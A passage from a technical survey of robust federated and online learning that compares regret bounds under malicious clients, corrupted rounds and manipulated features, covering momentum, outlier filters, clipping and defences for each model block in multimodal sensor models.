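Both conditions are necessary for this method. In the three-client example, client 1 always reads 1 and client 2 always reads −1, so their running averages stay at 1 and −1 and momentum does not help. In another example from Dong and colleagues, each honest client reads 1 or −1 at random in every round, and the malicious client always acts as if it had read 1. Without momentum, the median corresponds to a reading of 1 in 75% of rounds, because both honest clients read −1 in the other 25%. The model is 0.5 on average, and regret grows by at least 1/8 per round.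 With momentum at β = 0.99, both honest clients' running averages are close to 0, and the median's average offset falls from 0.5 to about 0.04.

The noise term in Dong and colleagues' bound has the factor 1/h + hC², where h is the number of honest clients. They point to the division by h as a benefit of collaboration, but the full factor grows with h unless C is very small. With C = 0.5, it is 1.25 for four honest clients and 6.3 for 25. The benefit therefore appears in the bound mainly when C is zero, as it is for the trimmed mean without malicious clients.

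The experiments had 30 clients, five of them malicious. In a regression task with i.i.d. data, regret without momentum appeared to grow linearly when the malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates. With momentum, it grew sublinearly for all seven robust rules. When the clients' data differed, regret was linear with or without an attack, and momentum sometimes increased it. For a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, momentum again helped only with i.i.d. data. In one of the three attacks, the malicious clients copied an honest client's message, which is a form of data poisoning because it is equivalent to training on copies of that client's samples.

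### Attacks in a limited number of rounds

An attacker may also be active only some of the time. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, studied a single learner that receives one loss per round. Up to k of these losses may be corrupted by any amount. They count regret only over the clean rounds, although the learner does not know which rounds are clean.

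Their filter keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far and ignores any gradient more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. At most k gradients are corrupted, so at least one on the list is clean. The filter therefore never accepts a gradient more than twice as long as the longest clean one.

For example, suppose k is 2 and the list contains lengths of 1, 1 and 1.2. A corrupted gradient of length 50 joins the list and replaces one of the 1s. The shortest entry is still 1, so the filter ignores the new gradient. The filter also ignores a second one, of length 60. A third, of length 70, would break the assumption, fill the list with corrupted gradients and get through.

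With online gradient descent, the filter guarantees a regret of at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where D is now the diameter of the whole parameter range and G the length of the longest clean gradient. With T = 10,000, D = 2 and G = 1, this is 408 for k = 0, 1,248 for k = 100 and 8,534 for k = 1,000. As in the bound of Zhang and Cutkosky, corruption does not change the rate as long as k grows no faster than √T.

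Van Erven and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In their construction, the gradients of the first k rounds are G or −G at random, and an adversary then labels all the gradients of one sign as outliers. The learner cannot know which sign that will be, so its expected regret is at least DGk/4. A version for strongly convex losses gives a lower bound of G²k/(16μ). If a fixed share of rounds may be corrupted, k grows in proportion to T, so worst-case regret is linear in T. The losses in the first construction are i.i.d., so similar data alone does not remove the problem in this model.

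The one exception is when the gradients are i.i.d. and the outliers are defined as the longest ones, for example the longest 10%. Regret is then of order √(T log T), even though the number of outliers grows linearly with T. The filter estimates the length that separates outliers from the other gradients and accepts only gradients that are clearly shorter. This suits sensor faults that produce extreme values, but it does not cover flipped labels or generated samples, whose gradients can have an ordinary length.

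In a federation, the model of van Erven and colleagues fits short attacks better than lasting ones. If a few clients stay malicious throughout, a fixed share of rounds includes an attacker. Counting each of these rounds as an outlier makes k proportional to T and ignores the honest updates in the same rounds. Dong and colleagues assume malicious clients in every round and use the honest majority, so their results are more informative in that case.

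### Sublinear regret on manipulated data

Some algorithms have sublinear regret even though attackers may be active throughout. Li, Wen and Xia (2023), in *Robust Decentralized Online Learning against Malicious Data Generators and Dynamic Feedback Delays*, studied how to classify network traffic. Several agents each train a classifier and exchange models with their neighbours, without a central server. Some traffic sources change the features of their data so that it is assigned a class they prefer. The true labels reach the agents after a varying delay.

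The two algorithms are RDOC-O, for ordinary attackers, and RDOC-C, for clairvoyant ones. Each agent's regret bound is sublinear under what the paper calls mild conditions, and in tests the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, settled at about 0.85. In *Robust Decentralized Online Learning against Targeted and Untargeted Malicious Data Feature Manipulation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary attackers, who see an outdated model, from clairvoyant ones, who see the latest. They propose RDOC-TO and RDOC-TC for attackers who want a particular class and RDOC-U for those who only want to cause errors, and report sublinear regret for all three.

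An earlier method for a single classifier, by Li, Liang and Tizghadam, in *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay*, shows how such a result is possible. Its definition of regret compares the learner with the best fixed classifier on the same manipulated features and the true labels. For attackers who see an outdated model, the algorithm is gradient descent with delayed labels, and the bound is

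Reg_T ≤ 2QZ√(1 + 4τ) · √T

where Q limits the length of the gradients, Z limits the size of the classifier's parameters and τ is the delay in rounds. A delay of ten rounds makes the bound 6.4 times as large. The share of malicious samples does not appear, because the gradient on a manipulated sample is the correct gradient of the loss that counts.

A clairvoyant attacker is harder to defend against because the manipulated features depend on the current classifier. The second algorithm reconstructs the original features from the attacker's best response. This requires knowing how heavily the attacker's objective penalizes changes to the features and, after the delay, which samples were malicious. With half of the samples malicious and a delay of ten rounds, this algorithm reached 93% accuracy and the simpler one 91%.

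The choice of regret suits this problem, which Li and colleagues classify as test-time evasion (an attempt to fool a classifier in use) rather than data poisoning. A network has to classify manipulated traffic correctly, so those samples belong in the loss, whereas the corrupted samples in data poisoning are not part of the task. If the RDOC proofs use the same definition of regret, they neither contradict the linear results of Dong and colleagues nor solve the poisoning problem.

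Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Decentralized Online Optimization Against Malicious Agents*, study a setting closer to that of Dong and colleagues. Their algorithm, ROOO, has a sublinear regret bound even though malicious agents may send arbitrary information to their neighbours. By the three-client argument, no such bound can hold for every set of honest losses if regret is measured on the honest agents' average loss. The result must therefore exclude the sets of losses that rule out such a bound, use outside information or compare the learner with a different benchmark.

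Changing the comparison can greatly change the regret. Dong and colleagues describe earlier work on decentralised learning that allows any weighted average of the clients' losses. In the three-client example, all the weight could go to client 1, for which w = 1 is perfect. The regret would then fall from 0.5 per round to zero, even though the model would still be bad for client 2.

### Attacker, data and comparison

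The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Result | Attacker | Honest data | Losses that count | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Theorem 2 | None; noise changes each gradient coordinate by at most ρ_m | Any | Noisy data, as stated | √T + Tρ_max |
| Dong and colleagues, robust rules | A minority of clients sends anything | Any, within a limited spread | Honest clients | T |
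| Dong and colleagues, with momentum | A minority of clients sends anything | i.i.d. | Expected honest loss | √T or log T |
| van Erven and colleagues, list filter | Corrupts up to k rounds | Any | Clean rounds | √T + k |
| van Erven and colleagues, length filter | Affects only the longest gradients | i.i.d. | Clean rounds | √(T log T) |
| Li and colleagues, outdated model | Changes features, not labels | Any | Manipulated features with true labels | √T |

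All six results assume convex losses, and those of Dong and colleagues also require strong convexity. For a multimodal model, the results therefore apply only in cases such as a single-layer head on frozen encoders.

The same model can have linear or sublinear regret depending on which clients' losses are counted. In the three-client example with the plain mean, the model settles at 1/3, and its regret on the honest clients' losses grows by 1/18 per round. If the poisoned client's losses are counted too, 1/3 is the best possible model and average regret tends to zero. Stochastic regret would compare the model with the best model for the distribution that produces the honest data. If honest clients read 1 and −1 equally often, that best model is 0, and the average regret is again at least 1/18.

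### Which defences could make every block's deviation fall

None of the theorems with malicious clients analyzes a multimodal model block by block, so the following is an inference from the round-by-round penalty. The total sums the deviations of all blocks over the rounds, so the block whose deviation falls most slowly determines how fast the penalty grows. Suppose the deviation is 1/√t in the accelerometer encoder, zero in the gyroscope encoder and a constant 0.01 in the head. After 10,000 rounds, the accelerometer encoder has contributed 199 and the head 100. After a million rounds, they have contributed 1,999 and 10,000, so protecting only the encoders would still leave a penalty that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

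A fixed clipping limit τ_m for each block allows poisoning to move the average by up to 2δτ_m in every round, so clipping lowers the constant in the regret penalty but not its rate. Reducing the limit over time would also shorten honest updates, because honest clients with different data still have large gradients at the best shared model. In the three-client example, the honest gradients are 1 and −1 at w = 0. Robust aggregation in each block has the same problem, because the honest gradients remain spread out. Mixing can make the constant smaller but does not change the rate either.

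Combining momentum with a robust rule could make every deviation fall if all honest clients draw i.i.d. data from the same source. Momentum averages each parameter separately, so it reduces chance differences in every block. But phones carried by different people produce lasting differences, and the data change whenever a person's activity does, so the i.i.d. condition is unlikely to hold for motion sensors. It might hold approximately for identical machines that do the same work.

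If a server permanently removes every poisoned client after a fixed number of rounds and keeps every honest one, the penalty is constant in every block. A removal delay that grows like √T would still be acceptable. These conditions fail if attackers stay within the detection threshold or if the server permanently excludes an honest client with rare data.

If honest clients are similar, the server could tighten the threshold as it gathers evidence. If the noise in a client's updates has a standard deviation of 1, a lasting shift well above 3/√t would stand out after t rounds. An attacker who shifted its updates by 3/√t in every round would add a total shift of less than 6√T over T rounds. If honest clients have lasting differences, the threshold has to stay above those differences, and attackers can keep deviating up to that threshold.

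The impossibility argument fails if the server can learn which clients are honest from something other than their updates. *Online Decentralized Federated Multi-task Learning With Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses properties of the wireless signal, such as its strength, to estimate the probability that a message is malicious. In its simulations, regret was sublinear even when most clients were malicious. But a genuine phone with a manipulated sensor still transmits a normal signal, so the signal would probably not reveal data poisoning. Trusted samples of each modality would address data poisoning more directly.

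**Corrected features.** Prototypes that average over all rounds recover gradually after an attack ends. In the earlier example, a false report during the first 100 rounds leaves an error of 0.2 at round 100 and 20/t after that. These errors add up to about 92 between rounds 100 and 10,000, and their total grows only like log T. If the resulting gradient error shrinks in proportion, this part of the penalty is sublinear. If the false reports continue, the error stays at 0.2 and the penalty is linear. Wang and colleagues do not prove that their correction lowers ρ_max over time.

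Each of these conditions must hold separately among the clients that record each modality. If most of the few clients with microphones are malicious, they can therefore make the penalty grow linearly over time through the audio encoder alone.

In practice, a linear penalty can be smaller than a sublinear one. A constant deviation of 0.001 per round adds up to less than 2√T until round 4,000,000, which a device training once a minute would take more than seven years to reach. For most real training runs, lowering the constant may matter more than changing the growth rate.
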